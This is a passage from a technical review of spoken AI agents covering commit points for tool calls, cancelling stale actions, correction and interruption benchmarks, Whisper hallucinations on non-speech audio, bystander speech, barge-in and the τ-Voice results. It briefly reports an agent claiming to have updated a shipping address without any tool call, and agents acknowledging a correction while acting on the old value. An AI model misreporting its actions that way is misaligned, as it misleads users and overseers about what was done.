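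Wang and colleagues also suggest delaying irreversible tool calls until the device has played the relevant proposal. They did not test this rule, and their prototype cannot tell which proposal a stretch of audio contains. Playback is weak evidence of consent, because a passing bus can drown out a sentence the device has played in full.

Even when the user has heard everything, "ok" can be a backchannel, a sign that they are listening rather than agreeing. Popoca Moran and colleagues played an "ok" over the agent's speech during price negotiations. The agent registered an agreement in 3 of 15 calls with Pipecat and 2 of 15 with LiveKit, both at default settings, and in no calls with GPT-Live. These counts are too small to rank the systems, but they show that the fault occurs.

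### Holding back actions until the commit point

*Speculative Interaction Agents* (Hooper, Kang and colleagues, May 2026) uses a commit point to separate early work from early consequences, similar to the commitment boundary Xu and colleagues describe. Its method, speculative tool calling, lets the model write tool calls from a partial request and correct them later.

Developers first sort the tools by hand. Tools that only read information, such as a balance lookup, may run immediately, but the system holds back tools that change something, such as a transfer, until the commit point. Hooper and colleagues took the idea from computer processors, which can prepare a write to memory but carry it out only once the instruction is final.

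Each call has a number. The model modifies a call by issuing a new one with the same number and removes a call with a removal command. Removing a call also cancels any calls that depend on its result. If a read-only tool has already run on a wrong guess, the system discards the result, provided it has not yet entered the model's context. If the model modifies or removes a held transfer, the original version never runs.

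The commit point arrives when both of these conditions hold:

1. The system has received the final update of the user's request.
2. The model has either issued a call with a higher number than any before it, which implies that it has finished editing the earlier calls, or has chosen to pause, which indicates that the plan needs no further changes.

The held calls then start as soon as any results they depend on are available.

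The first condition relies on endpointing, so a detector that ends the turn too early also makes the commit point earlier. This is why drafting early with a 0.5 s timer credits the savings account in the transfer example. It sends the wrong call 0.1 s sooner than the ordinary 0.5 s timer does, because the draft is ready.

Sorting the tools also takes judgement. A credit check reads data, but it can leave a mark on the customer's file.

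Hooper and colleagues tested the method with OpenAI's Realtime API on 500 examples from each of two benchmarks. On HotpotQA, whose questions require several searches, latency fell from 4.5 to 3.6 s (a reported 1.3 times speedup) and accuracy from 71.6 to 71.0 percent. On TinyAgent, a set of personal-assistant tasks, latency fell from 7.6 to 4.4 s (1.7 times) and accuracy from 54.9 to 53.2 percent. Two small models they trained for the method ran 1.6 to 2.2 times faster and lost 1.1 to 3.5 percentage points of accuracy.

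These tests simulated the arrival of text from synthetic speech. Hooper and colleagues also collected 177 natural spoken requests, with hesitations and changes of mind, and the advantage disappeared on these. With the small Qwen model, speculation reduced accuracy from 22.0 to 13.6 percent and raised latency from 9.3 to 14.3 s because the model repeated actions. The small Llama model also became slower and less accurate. The latency figures are averages over only 10 requests, but the results suggest that the method had the most trouble with natural speech, which it was meant to handle.

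### Cancelling an action that has already started

Some actions can still be reversed for a short time after they start. *RASSG* (Hu and Wang, 2026) studies this window and defines "stale execution" as an action that passes its point of no return with a value the user did not ultimately want. Stale execution counts as an error even if the agent makes the correct call later.

Their system launches a tool when three recognition results in a row contain the same value. New results arrive about every 0.96 s. In the transfer example, "savings" would appear in the results at 1.92 and 2.88 s, and "checking" would replace it before a third match. After a longer pause the call would start, and the system would then have to decide whether to cancel it. It makes that decision at the last moment when a cancellation can still take effect, and cancels if

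C_stale × p > C_cancel + β × g × (1 − p)

Here p is the predicted probability that the value is wrong or will change, C_stale is the penalty for a stale execution, C_cancel is the penalty for cancelling, g is the number of seconds of useful work that cancelling would waste, and β is the penalty for each second of delay. If the penalties are 10 units for a stale transfer, 1 for a cancellation and 1 for each second of delay, and the call has been running for 0.5 s, the system cancels once p exceeds about 14 percent. It can cancel when it hears "no", before the customer names the other account.

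On 1,200 synthetic recordings that contained corrections, RASSG produced stale executions in 3.15 percent of cases. With the same launches but no such cancellation, the rate was 49.92 percent. Waiting for the end of the utterance reduced the rate to 0.58 percent, but successful calls then finished an average of 8.676 s after the user spoke the final value, compared with 3.676 s for RASSG.

Hu and Wang also compared their method with an adaptation of speculative tool calling, which had a stale rate of 50.00 percent. The adaptation runs the first proposed call immediately and omits the hold until final confirmation, so the figure does not measure the protection that Hooper and colleagues' commit point provides. With the hold, speculative tool calling would behave in this test like waiting for the end of the utterance.

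The results were much worse on the human recordings from Full-Duplex-Bench-v3. RASSG's stale rate was 57.00 percent, and even waiting for the end gave 40.00 percent. In most of RASSG's stale cases, the software that turned speech into tool calls produced a wrong call even after receiving the complete request, an error that better timing cannot prevent. All the tools were simulated, with fixed running times and known cancellation windows, which a real bank's software may not offer.

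### Heartbeat Thinking

Hooper and colleagues' system interrupts the model whenever new words or tool results arrive, which can cut off a tool call before the model has finished writing it. Heartbeat Thinking, from October, avoids this by letting each piece of work finish while the user is speaking. Every 0.5 s, it starts a new run of a model called the Thinker on the latest transcript, with at most two runs at a time. Completed reasoning and tool results go into a shared record that later runs can use. When the user stops speaking, the system cancels unfinished work and passes the complete request and the record to a second model, the Responder, which reuses the results that still fit and makes any remaining calls.

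Zhang and colleagues tested this design on the Full-Duplex-Bench-v3 recordings. The final spoken answer began an average of 4.39 s after the user finished speaking. A version modelled on SHANKS, which discards work that misses a fixed time window, took 6.90 s, and Pipecat, the fastest ordinary cascade they tested, took 8.08 s. The first correct tool call started an average of 4.37 s before the user finished speaking.

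The faster answers did not always lead to more completed tasks. Heartbeat Thinking completed 65.0 percent of the tasks, compared with 57.0 percent for the SHANKS-style version, 63.0 percent for Pipecat, 67.0 percent for LiveKit, and 75.0 percent for another cascade, Hugging Face's Speech-to-Speech.

In 70.6 percent of the recordings in which the user explicitly changed their mind, the system replaced an outdated call with a correct one before the user finished speaking. But in 4.0 percent of all recordings, the answer used wrong or outdated results even though the system had also made a correct call. In the coffee-maker case, the system ran a data-changing tool while the customer was still talking. Under Hooper and colleagues' rule, that call would have waited until the commit point, by which time the system would have heard the budget. A system could combine the two approaches by using Heartbeat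 Thinking's overlapping runs to prepare the work and waiting for the commit point before changing the cart.

### Tests of corrections and interruptions

For Full-Duplex-Bench-v3, 12 people recorded 100 requests in their own words, with pauses, false starts and corrections. Many tasks need a chain of tool calls. In one, the caller wants to convert 1,000 dollars to euros, change the account that pays a credit card bill and check the card's benefits. A system passes a task only if it calls exactly the expected tools with every parameter correct. The table shows pass rates for all tasks and for those with a self-correction, and the rate of tool calls made before the user finished.

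| System | All tasks passed | Self-corrections passed | Early tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime | 60.0% | 58.8% | 10.8% |
| Gemini Live 3.1 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 16.9% |
| Gemini Live 2.5 | 49.0% | 47.1% | 17.9% |
| Cascade (Whisper, GPT-4o and OpenAI's synthesiser) | 45.0% | 17.6% | not given |
| Grok | 43.0% | 29.4% | 41.6% |
| Ultravox v0.7 | 41.0% | 35.3% | 23.2% |

GPT-Realtime made the fewest early calls and handled corrections best, while Grok made the most and handled corrections poorly. This pattern is only suggestive because it comes from so few systems. The cascade did worst of all because its recogniser finalised the text too soon. Only 21 scenarios contain a self-correction, so one recording can shift a score by about five points.

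Lin and colleagues also found that a model that makes more early tool calls does not necessarily speak too early more often. Grok often called tools silently while the user was talking and spoke too early in 25.5 percent of its turns. Ultravox made fewer early calls but spoke too early in 47.9 percent of its turns, often with a filler sentence.

Although the recordings are the same, the pass rates are not comparable with those for Heartbeat Thinking because Zhang and colleagues used a different judge model and did not penalise extra calls during the early phase. The original benchmark fails a system for any unexpected call, even a harmless lookup that the system later corrects. Its tools are mock-ups that respond instantly, so it does not test whether an agent can cancel a slow action in time. The systems it tested also predate GPT-Live.

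Modi, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *EchoChain*, tested what happens when the user changes a request while the agent is answering. They identified three patterns of failure:

- **Contextual inertia**: the agent acknowledges the new information but does not apply it correctly. In one example, it accepts a limit on caffeine and still recommends a caffeinated drink.
- **Interruption amnesia**: the agent loses an earlier requirement after the interruption, such as giving every time in two time zones.
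- **Objective displacement**: the agent answers the interruption and abandons the original task.

Contextual inertia would be the most deceptive of these failures in a bank call, because the agent could tell the customer "checking, of course" while continuing with the savings account.

Grok passed 48.5 percent of 200 interrupted conversations, GPT-Realtime 45.0 percent, Amazon's Nova Sonic 2 26.5 percent and Gemini Live 2.5 16.5 percent. The models probably fail less often in ordinary use, because the benchmark includes only conversations in which an automatic check had flagged a failure by one of the models.

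To isolate the effect of the interruption, Modi and colleagues reran 48 of the conversations on all four models, delivering the new information after the agent had finished speaking. Failures fell 40.2 percent, from 92 to 55. Some of that drop may come from selection, since conversations chosen because they had produced a failure are likely to go better on a second attempt. EchoChain includes no real transactions, so it measures whether the agent's answer takes the change into account, not whether the agent goes on to make a wrong tool call.

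*DuplexSLA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that a fast design can lose accuracy. Its full-duplex model, also called DuplexSLA, produces speech and a separate text stream for tool calls in 160 ms steps, so it can call a tool without waiting for the turn to end or interrupting itself. On 900 requests for in-car and smart-home functions, it completed 85.56 percent correctly with an average delay of 0.64 s, while a cascade completed 91.33 percent with a delay of 2.77 s. The accuracy gap was widest for requests with several actions, where DuplexSLA scored 75.00 percent and the cascade 89.33 percent.

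For requests with a single action, the average delays were 0.67 s for DuplexSLA and 2.33 s for the cascade. If these delays are counted from the end of the word "savings" in the transfer example, DuplexSLA would send its call at 2.27 s, just before the customer says "no", and the cascade would send its call at 3.93 s, after the correction. DuplexSLA might learn to wait in such cases, but none of the benchmark's three categories of tool request is designed to test corrections. The scoring also accepts a call up to 1 s before the user's words warrant it.

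## Background sound mistaken for speech, commands or interruptions

An agent that waits for the commit point will still act on the wrong request if background sound has changed the words it received. Ivry, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Voice Agents under Acoustic Stress*, list three decisions that sound can disturb: what the agent understands, whose words it follows and when it acts. The first two can go wrong even when the agent acts at the right time. Wordless sound can also be mistaken for a request or make the agent stop mid-answer.

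### Masked words

In an example from Ivry and colleagues, a user asks an assistant to send a package to fifteen Oak Street, noise covers part of the number, and the package goes to fifty Oak Street. The two words differ mainly in the stress and length of the second syllable and in the final "n". A noise can hide those few tenths of a second and leave the rest of the sentence clear. The recogniser then picks the more likely word and passes on a complete, plausible instruction. In the bank call, "Send fifteen euros to Anna" would become a transfer of fifty euros.

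Word error rate, the usual measure of speech recognition accuracy, doesn't show how serious a mistake is. It is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. In a five-word sentence, hearing "fifty" for "fifteen" gives an error rate of 20 percent, and so does dropping the word "to".

A high error rate in noise does not prove that the noise caused the errors. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) tested OpenAI's Whisper speech recogniser on speech mixed with noise at five levels. The large-v3 version had a word error rate of 34.5 percent, but it also had a rate of 31.8 percent on a larger set of Malaysian speech without the added noise. Tests of whole voice agents also need a clean-audio baseline, because agents in *τ-Voice* (2026) completed only 31 to 51 percent of tasks even with clean audio.

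Ivry and colleagues propose giving an agent the same task twice, once with the original recording and once with an altered copy. In their example, silence replaces the word "fifteen", and the agent should ask for the number before it places the order. An agent that guesses fifteen fails the test even though the package arrives, because the number was not in the altered recording. The outcomes in the example are hypothetical, and the method still needs trials on real agents.

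### Text from sound without speech

Whisper can also write whole sentences that nobody spoke. Its decoder, which produces the transcript, predicts each piece of text from the audio and the preceding text. Zolkepli explains that when the audio offers little evidence, the decoder writes a sentence it has learned is common.

In 2024, Koenecke and colleagues tested Whisper on more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a collection of recordings for research on the language disorder aphasia. About 1 percent of the transcripts contained phrases or sentences that were not in the audio. Of these invented passages, 38 percent included explicit harms, such as violent content or false claims of authority. Invented passages were more common for speakers with longer silent pauses.

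The rate is much higher when a clip contains no speech at all. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2025) reports that Whisper large-v3 invented text for 40.3 percent of 301,317 such files. "Thank you" and "thanks for watching" together made up 35 percent of the inventions, probably because Whisper learned from video subtitles. "Okay" made up 0.94 percent, or about one file in 260. That is rare, but if the bank's agent has just asked "Shall I send it?", it could mistake an invented "okay" for confirmation.

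The length of a clip, as well as the sound in it, affects whether Whisper invents text. In a smaller experiment, Barański and colleagues cut or joined files to set lengths. Whisper invented text for 52.1 percent of 1-second clips, 11.6 percent of 10-second clips and 62.3 percent of 30-second clips. The same sound often produced different text at different lengths, so a developer cannot simply list the dangerous noises.

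An effective remedy is to run voice activity detection first and give the recogniser only the parts that contain speech. In Barański and colleagues' tests on speech with other sounds added before or after it, the Silero detector reduced the share of files with detected invented text from 21.3 to 0.2 percent. The word error rate, which can exceed 100 percent because extra words count as errors, fell from 104.8 to 8.0 percent. An older detector, WebRTC, reduced the share of files with invented text only to 12.5 percent. Most cascades already have a detector, so the remaining danger is sounds that it mistakes for speech, such as a cough.

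Deleting phrases that the speech recognizer is known to invent from the transcript also helps, but the list of phrases has to leave out anything users really say. Barański and colleagues' list contains "thanks for watching" but not "okay" or "thank you", so it would not remove the false confirmation in the bank call.

Another approach is to train the recogniser on recordings without speech, so that it learns to output no text when nobody is speaking. Zolkepli compared the standard Whisper model with a Malay version trained this way.

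| Test | Whisper large-v3 | Malay version trained on non-speech |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote words over room tone | 61.9% | 16.7% |
| Wrote words over music | 97.0% | 31.0% |
| Wrote words over other non-speech sound | 89.9% | 9.3% |
| Recovered phrases that somebody did speak | 69.8% | 41.1% |

The Malay version would have ranked first in a test that used only silence and noise, partly because it has become less likely to produce any text at all. It produced none for 58.0 percent of clips that contained repeated speech, which would be a serious fault when a customer dictates "four four four".

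Zolkepli then trained large-v3 on non-speech clips with empty transcripts and on synthetic voices speaking the phrases Whisper tends to invent. The best version output words for 2.4 percent of the room-tone clips and recovered 82.7 percent of the spoken phrases. On real recordings without voices, it still output words 47.8 percent of the time, down from 99.9 percent.

Other researchers have changed the model's internal computation instead. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports over 80 percent less invented text on non-speech audio, with no loss of accuracy on speech. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) reduced the rate for large-v3 from 86.88 to 27.33 percent by adjusting the model's internal signals as it runs. Barański and colleagues measured 40.3 percent for the same model, less than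 half that starting rate. These rates depend so much on the choice of clips and settings that only comparisons within one study are very informative.

Newer recognisers also produce text when there is no speech. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), a paper on recognising whispered speech, reports that Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each did this for 25.2 percent of noise-only files, and Funasr-ASR for 29.3 percent. The paper's own model, which learns to estimate how uncertain the signal is, did so for 4.5 percent.

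### Speech-to-speech models in silence and room noise

A speech-to-speech model can start talking when nobody has spoken to it. In *Causal Analysis and Mitigation of Spurious Onsets in Full-Duplex Speech LLMs*, Nishi (2026) let Moshi and PersonaPlex, a model derived from Moshi, answer one request and then gave them five minutes of digital silence. Moshi started speaking again in 30 percent of 40 trials and PersonaPlex in 27.5 percent, typically after almost three minutes.

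At every unprompted start, the probability of speech jumped from less than one in a billion to at least 96 percent within a single 80 ms frame, so these starts were not chance draws from a small, constant probability of speaking. The model feeds its own silent output back in as context, and that history eventually triggers speech. Discarding the model's least likely outputs would not help, because by then speech is the most likely one.

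Nishi's remedy runs a second copy of the model in which silence replaces the user's latest words. If both copies are about equally likely to speak, the words cannot be the reason, and the system blocks the model's speech. In held-out tests with faint microphone noise, this blocked every unprompted start and kept nearly all genuine answers. The check fits within the 80 ms frame. But Nishi tested only one spoken request and noise from one device, and the method could wrongly block a reply to an earlier request, such as "Speak in ten seconds".

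Ordinary room noise can also make the content of an agent's answers worse. In *An LLM Is All You Need*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) converted an existing language model into a full-duplex system. An early version, trained only on clean audio, scored 4.31 out of 5 on a question-answering test, but 1.10 when the same audio included faint room noise. The part of the model that processes the user's audio produced a stronger signal for the empty room than for speech, and the model added that signal to its own words as it answered. Training that part on noisy audio removed the difference between clean and noisy conditions, although the test had only 13 questions.

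The *GPT-4o System Card* (OpenAI, 2024) reports that, in rare cases during testing, the model unintentionally imitated the user's voice when answering. In the published example, which followed noisy input, it exclaimed "No!" and continued in a voice like the tester's. OpenAI responded with a separate classifier that checks whether the output matches the approved voice and stops the conversation if it does not.

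### Speech meant for someone else

Even a correct transcript can cause a wrong action if the words were not meant for the agent. Device-directedness detection estimates whether a speaker is talking to the device or to somebody else. Endpointing cannot tell the two apart, because remarks to other people also have a beginning and an end. Detectors use the sound of the voice, the words and signs of uncertainty in the speech recogniser.

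*Selective Attention System (SAS)* (2026), a paper on a detector that runs on the device, traces the modern approach to work by Mallidi and colleagues, who reached an equal error rate of 5.2 percent. This means that, with its threshold set to make the two error rates equal, their detector accepted 5.2 percent of stray speech and rejected 5.2 percent of real requests. At that setting, if a family said 200 sentences a day near the device without addressing it, the detector would mistake about ten of them for requests. It would also ignore about one in 19 real requests.

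Smart speakers use a wake word, such as "Alexa", to limit what they respond to, but this has not prevented accidents. In January 2017, a presenter on a San Diego television station repeated the words of a child who had ordered a dollhouse through an Amazon Echo, and viewers reported that their Echos had tried to order one too. In 2018, an Echo in Portland, Oregon, recorded a family's private conversation and sent it to one of their contacts. According to Amazon, the device mistook a word in the conversation for "Alexa" and later words for a request to send a message. It then asked "To whom?", mistook more of the conversation for a contact's name, asked for confirmation and detected the word "right".

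The Portland case shows a weakness of spoken confirmation. The request and the confirmation came from the same background conversation through the same microphone, so the confirmation was not an independent check on the request. An agent in an open call has no wake word, so the same failure would take one fewer mistake.

A third person's words can also alter a genuine request. Ivry and colleagues cite research by Lee and colleagues in which voice assistants mistook another speaker's interjection for the user's correction. If the bank customer says "fifteen" and a visitor talking about something else says "fifty", the agent may change the amount even though it recognized both numbers correctly.

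Language models can often tell from the conversation whom a speaker is addressing. *Who Is Talking to the Agent?* (2026) tested three models on 880 turns with a clear addressee, 240 for the agent and 640 for another person in a virtual environment. Two models, from the Qwen and Mistral families, classified 99.5 and 98.6 percent of the turns correctly. The third, Nemotron, answered every turn meant for it but also 61.9 percent of those meant for the other person, even when the speaker named that person. Developers therefore cannot assume that a given model will identify the addressee correctly, even in clear cases.

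### Stray speech while the agent is talking

In *Full-Duplex-Bench v1.5*, Lin, Kuan and colleagues (2025) tested what agents do when they hear speech meant for someone else while they are answering. The benchmark has 499 clips: 100 with background speech, 100 with side conversations, 99 with backchannels and 200 with real interruptions.

All the voices are synthetic. In a side conversation, the user talks to someone else ("Hey Grandma, I'm fine"), 8 dB quieter than normal and with slight reflections, as if turned away. The background clips have a different voice talking about an unrelated topic, muffled, echoing and 15 dB quieter, or about 3 percent of the original power. In both cases the agent should carry on with what it was saying. In the table, "answered" means the agent responded to the stray speech, and "carried on" means it resumed its own sentence. The last row comes from the finished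 version of Chen and colleagues' system, published in November 2026.

| System | Background speech: answered | Background speech: carried on | Side conversation: answered | Side conversation: carried on | Real interruptions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Realtime | 93% | 4% | 91% | 2% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Live | 70% | 30% | 0% | 99% | 33% |
| Freeze-Omni | 63% | 25% | 58% | 25% | 72% |
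| Moshi | 21% | 7% | 20% | 19% | 50% |
| Nova Sonic | 1% | 98% | 10% | 90% | 24% |
| Chen and colleagues | 6% | 23% | 8% | 25% | 42% |

GPT-4o Realtime stopped within about 0.2 s for almost any voice, so it was the best at handling real interruptions but the worst at ignoring everything else. Amazon's Nova Sonic ignored nearly all stray speech but also talked through most interruptions. Gemini answered a faint stranger in 70 percent of cases but never answered the side conversations, which were louder. It may have relied on the wording, since a remark to Grandma is clearly meant for someone else, while a stranger's sentence on a new topic could be a new request.

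Chen and colleagues point out that their system answers stray speech less often than Moshi or Freeze-Omni, an open-source system built around an unmodified language model. But their system continued its answer in only about a quarter of cases. In the rest it said something unrelated, expressed confusion or fell silent, so the background voice still disrupted the answer. Moshi has the same problem despite its low rates.

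The commercial models in the table date from 2024 and 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about current products. The trade-off between stopping when users interrupt and ignoring bystanders is more likely to persist, because a real interruption and a stray remark can begin with the same sound.

### Noise and echo mistaken for barge-in

Non-speech sounds can also interrupt an agent. *Semantic-Aware Interruption Detection in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Xia, Mu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SID-Bench, which tests whether systems can tell real interruptions from other sound. It has 3,700 clips: 3,200 from recorded human conversations in Chinese and English, 200 of noise such as rain or typing, and 300 of near-silence with traces of breathing or microphone hiss. In SID-Bench, an interruption starts at the first word that shows a new intention, so in "uh-huh, but what about the fee?" the agent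 should stop at "but" or soon after.

| System | False stops in 300 near-silent clips | False stops in 200 noise clips | Average delay before stopping for a real interruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSMN-VAD (stops for any detected speech) | 159 | 37 | 0 s |
| Freeze-Omni with Silero | 67 | 10 | 0.17 s |
| FireRedChat (detector built to resist other sounds) | 0 | 49 | 1.05 s |
| Moshi | 168 | 64 | 2.52 s |
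| Xia and colleagues' model | 10 | 3 | 0.39 s |

A detector that does well in a quiet room can fail in a noisy one. FireRedChat ignored every breath and hiss but stopped for about a quarter of the noise clips. To reflect how errors affect the user, Xia and colleagues convert each one into seconds. A false stop counts as the full length of the turn, and a missed interruption counts as the length of the unwanted speech that follows it. On this measure, their model averages 0.71 s per clip, and the next best, Freeze-Omni, averages 2.13 s.

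Their model processes the recording as it grows and stops the agent only after three consecutive decisions that the user intends to interrupt. It still wrongly stopped the agent in about 14 percent of the conversation clips, even though it had an advantage over the systems it was compared with because its training data came from a process similar to the one that produced the benchmark.

The two benchmarks give different results for Moshi. On SID-Bench, it stopped wrongly in only 1 percent of the English conversation clips, many of which contain only backchannels. On Full-Duplex-Bench v1.5, it resumed its sentence after only 6 percent of backchannels. SID-Bench measures when the model stops, while Full-Duplex-Bench v1.5 evaluates what it says next, so a model can do well on the first and still fail to resume its sentence on the second.

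Echo cancellation guards against false barge-in triggered by the agent's own voice. It works well when the loudspeaker reproduces its signal faithfully, but a small phone loudspeaker distorts the signal at high volume, so part of the echo no longer matches the copy that the canceller subtracts. *A Small-footprint Acoustic Echo Cancellation Solution for Mobile Full-Duplex Speech Interactions* (2025) describes the usual solution, a second stage in which a neural network suppresses the remaining echo.

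The second stage has its own trade-off. If it suppresses too little echo, the agent picks up its own voice and stops speaking, but if it suppresses too much, it can remove the customer's "stop", because the customer is speaking over the sound that the network is trying to remove. Leftover echo could also be mistaken for the customer's answer. If the bank's agent says "Say yes to send the money", a remnant of its own "yes" might reach the recogniser.

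Talking through a stray sound can also cause problems. *How Should LLMs Listen While Speaking?* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of feeding the user's audio into a full-duplex model. Merging it with the model's own stream gave better answers to spoken questions, but when this version failed to stop for an interruption, the overlapping speech sometimes leaked into its reply and made it incoherent. Keeping the user's audio in a separate memory largely avoided this but gave weaker answers. The study tested interruptions by the user, but a loud television could plausibly have the same effect.

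### Noise suppression and isolating the main speaker

Many noise suppressors divide the sound into short slices of time and narrow bands of frequency, then turn down the parts that seem to contain mostly noise:

output(t, f) = M(t, f) × input(t, f)

Here t is the time slice, f is the frequency band and M is a number between 0 and 1 that a neural network estimates. If M is 0.1, the sound in that slice and band almost disappears. Speech and noise there shrink by the same factor, so the ratio between them doesn't change. The recording sounds cleaner overall because the noisiest parts are now quiet, but any speech in those parts is quiet too. Soft consonants and the ends of words, such as the final "n" of "fifteen", are at particular risk.

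Cleaner sound does not guarantee better recognition. Modern recognisers are trained on large amounts of noisy speech and can often use faint evidence that a noise suppressor would discard. *When De-noising Hurts* (2025), a study of medical speech recognition, finds no consensus in earlier research on whether noise suppression helps. Some of the studies it reviews found modern recognisers surprisingly robust without suppression, and one found that suppression can make recognition less fair to some groups of speakers. Barański and colleagues tried using a denoiser to stop Whisper from inventing sentences, but it did not help.

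Testing a noise suppressor with a speech recogniser can give misleading results. In *Too Good to Be True*, de Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann (2026) compared recognisers with human listeners on enhanced speech. Modern recognisers made errors more like the listeners' than simpler recognisers did. But modern recognisers use context to fill in damaged words, so a good score may reflect their guesswork more than the quality of the cleaned sound. Context helps little with names and account numbers, so a developer would need to test those separately.

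Target speaker extraction tries to keep only one person's voice, usually by comparing the sound with a sample of that voice. It can remove a television newsreader, whose speech ordinary suppression may keep. But it may also remove the voice of a second joint account holder who joins the call, or keep the television instead of the customer if the sample came from the television. It also cannot filter out what customers say when they turn away to speak to someone else, because the voice is still theirs.

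Ivry and colleagues recommend testing an agent with enhancement and speaker extraction switched on and off, on both the original and the altered recordings, and measuring task completion and added delay. A developer could also send the cleaned audio to the barge-in detector, which mainly has to determine whether the user is speaking, and the original to the recogniser, which needs the faint detail. The cleaned path would still need testing against hostile sound, since an attacker can target the denoiser.

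## What noise and delay cost on complete tasks

Neither word error rate nor response latency measures whether an agent did what the caller asked. One misheard letter in a confirmation code barely changes the word error rate but makes the code useless, so *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon et al., 2026) checks important names and codes separately. A quick reply can also be false. In one *τ-Voice* test call, the agent told the caller it had updated a shipping address, although it had made no tool call.

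End-to-end tests therefore check whether the database after the call contains the records that testers specified in advance for a correct call. For the bank customer, the call should add one payment of 200 euros to Anna, dated Friday, and change nothing else. Bogavelli and colleagues compute a hash, a short fingerprint of the whole database, and pass the agent only if the hash matches that of the correct version. An agent that dated the payment today or made it twice would fail.

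This check is strict, but it doesn't measure how serious a failure is. An agent that does nothing gets the same zero as one that sends the money to a stranger. An agent that invents a policy or skips a required confirmation can also pass if it reaches the correct final state, so Bogavelli and colleagues score such faults separately.

### How τ-Voice works

Researchers at Princeton University and Sierra, which builds customer-service agents, published the *τ-Voice* benchmark in March 2026. Its 278 tasks (114 in retail, 50 for an airline and 114 in telecoms) come from an existing benchmark for text agents and use the same tools, company policies and final check, so voice and text scores are directly comparable.

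The language model GPT-4.1 plays the caller. It receives a goal and writes each line, which a speech synthesiser reads aloud. The call advances in 200 ms steps, and the caller and the agent exchange audio in each step, so they can talk at the same time. The caller waits for 1 s of silence before answering. While the agent is speaking, the software checks every 2 s whether the caller should interrupt or say "mm-hmm".

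The clean condition uses American accents, with no background sound and no interruptions, but it still includes the compression of an ordinary phone line. The realistic condition adds:

- other accents
- street or indoor noise, a sudden sound such as a dog bark about once a minute, muffling and the loss of about 2 percent of audio frames
- interruptions, backchannels, coughs and remarks to other people

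In one three-minute call about exchanging a jigsaw puzzle, the caller interrupted Google's agent eight times. Twice, the agent did not respond to the caller. When the caller said "Give me a moment" to someone else, the agent stopped in the middle of its question to reply.

### The gap between voice and text

GPT-5, a reasoning model working in text, completed 85 percent of the tasks. The table shows the voice agents' results from the March paper and how much of each agent's gap to GPT-5 was already present with clean audio.

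| Agent | Clean | Realistic | Gap to GPT-5 already present in clean audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google (gemini-live-2.5-flash-native-audio) | 31% | 26% | 54 of 59 points |
| OpenAI (gpt-realtime-1.5) | 49% | 35% | 36 of 50 points |
| xAI (grok-voice-agent) | 51% | 38% | 34 of 47 points |

In this comparison, clean audio accounts for about 92 percent of the gap for Google's agent and 72 percent for the other two. Noise, accents and interruptions would then seem secondary.

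That result depends heavily on the choice of GPT-5, which can reason at length before it answers. GPT-4.1, a text model without that ability, completed 54 percent of tasks. xAI's agent trailed GPT-4.1 by 3 points in clean audio and 16 in realistic audio, so less than a fifth of the gap was already present in clean audio. OpenAI's agent trailed it by 5 points in clean audio and 19 in realistic audio. Much of the gap between the voice agents and GPT-5 may therefore reflect weaker reasoning, which better microphones would not fix.

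How the voice agents compare with GPT-4.1 varies widely by domain. In telecoms, xAI's agent completed 58 percent of tasks in clean audio, while GPT-4.1 completed 34 percent. In retail, GPT-4.1 completed 76 percent, more than any of the voice agents.

### Separating noise, accents and turn-taking

The researchers added one group of changes at a time to the clean retail calls to find out which part of the realistic condition hurt performance.

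| Retail condition | Google | OpenAI | xAI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 45% | 71% | 48% | 55% |
| Noise only | 40% | 67% | 46% | 51% |
| Accents only | 44% | 60% | 30% | 44% |
| Turn-taking only | 33% | 57% | 52% | 47% |
| All three | 30% | 45% | 39% | 38% |

Accents lowered scores the most on average, but almost entirely for OpenAI's and xAI's agents. Noise lowered each agent's score by only 2 to 4 points. That probably understates the effect of background sound, since *τ-Voice* counts coughs and remarks to other people as turn-taking, not as noise.

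Small differences in this table mean little. With 114 tasks, a score near 50 percent has a margin of error of about 9 points either way, if the tasks are treated as a random sample. Reusing the same tasks in each condition makes comparisons somewhat more precise, but the 4-point gain for xAI's agent with interruptions is probably not a real effect. The evidence is stronger for the total drop from clean to realistic audio, which was statistically significant for all three agents when the researchers pooled two runs of the retail tasks.

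Another weakness of the accent result is that the callers' personalities change along with their accents, as Bogavelli and colleagues point out. In the testing company Artificial Analysis's version, adapted from Sierra's public one, the voice description for the caller with a Bengali accent also specifies speech that sounds far away. An agent's failure with this caller may be due to the accent, the distant sound or both.

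Agents with better conversational timing didn't always complete more tasks either. In realistic audio, OpenAI's agent had the shortest average reaction time, 0.90 s, and responded to everything it should have. But it correctly ignored only 6 percent of backchannels, coughs and stray remarks. An earlier OpenAI model behaved similarly in Full-Duplex-Bench v1.5, stopping for almost any voice. xAI's agent was slower, at 1.15 s, and interrupted callers 84 times per 100 turns, yet it completed the most tasks.

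### Why the calls failed

Two reviewers examined 91 failed calls and recorded the first critical error in each. The calls came from two groups of tasks. Text models could do all the tasks in the first group, but most voice agents failed them even in clean audio. In the second group, most voice agents could do the tasks in clean audio but failed them in realistic audio.

| First critical error | Failed in clean audio | Failed only in realistic audio |
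|---|---|---|
| Agent reasoned wrongly | 13 | 16 |
| Agent misheard | 10 | 16 |
| Agent invented something | 6 | 6 |
| Agent did not respond or ran out of time | 5 | 5 |
| Simulated caller made the error | 9 | 5 |
| Total | 43 | 48 |

The agent was responsible for 79 percent of the failures in the first group and 90 percent in the second. These shares come from tasks chosen because they were unusually hard for voice agents, so they may not hold for failures in general. The reviewers initially agreed on 76 of the 91 calls and settled the rest by discussion.

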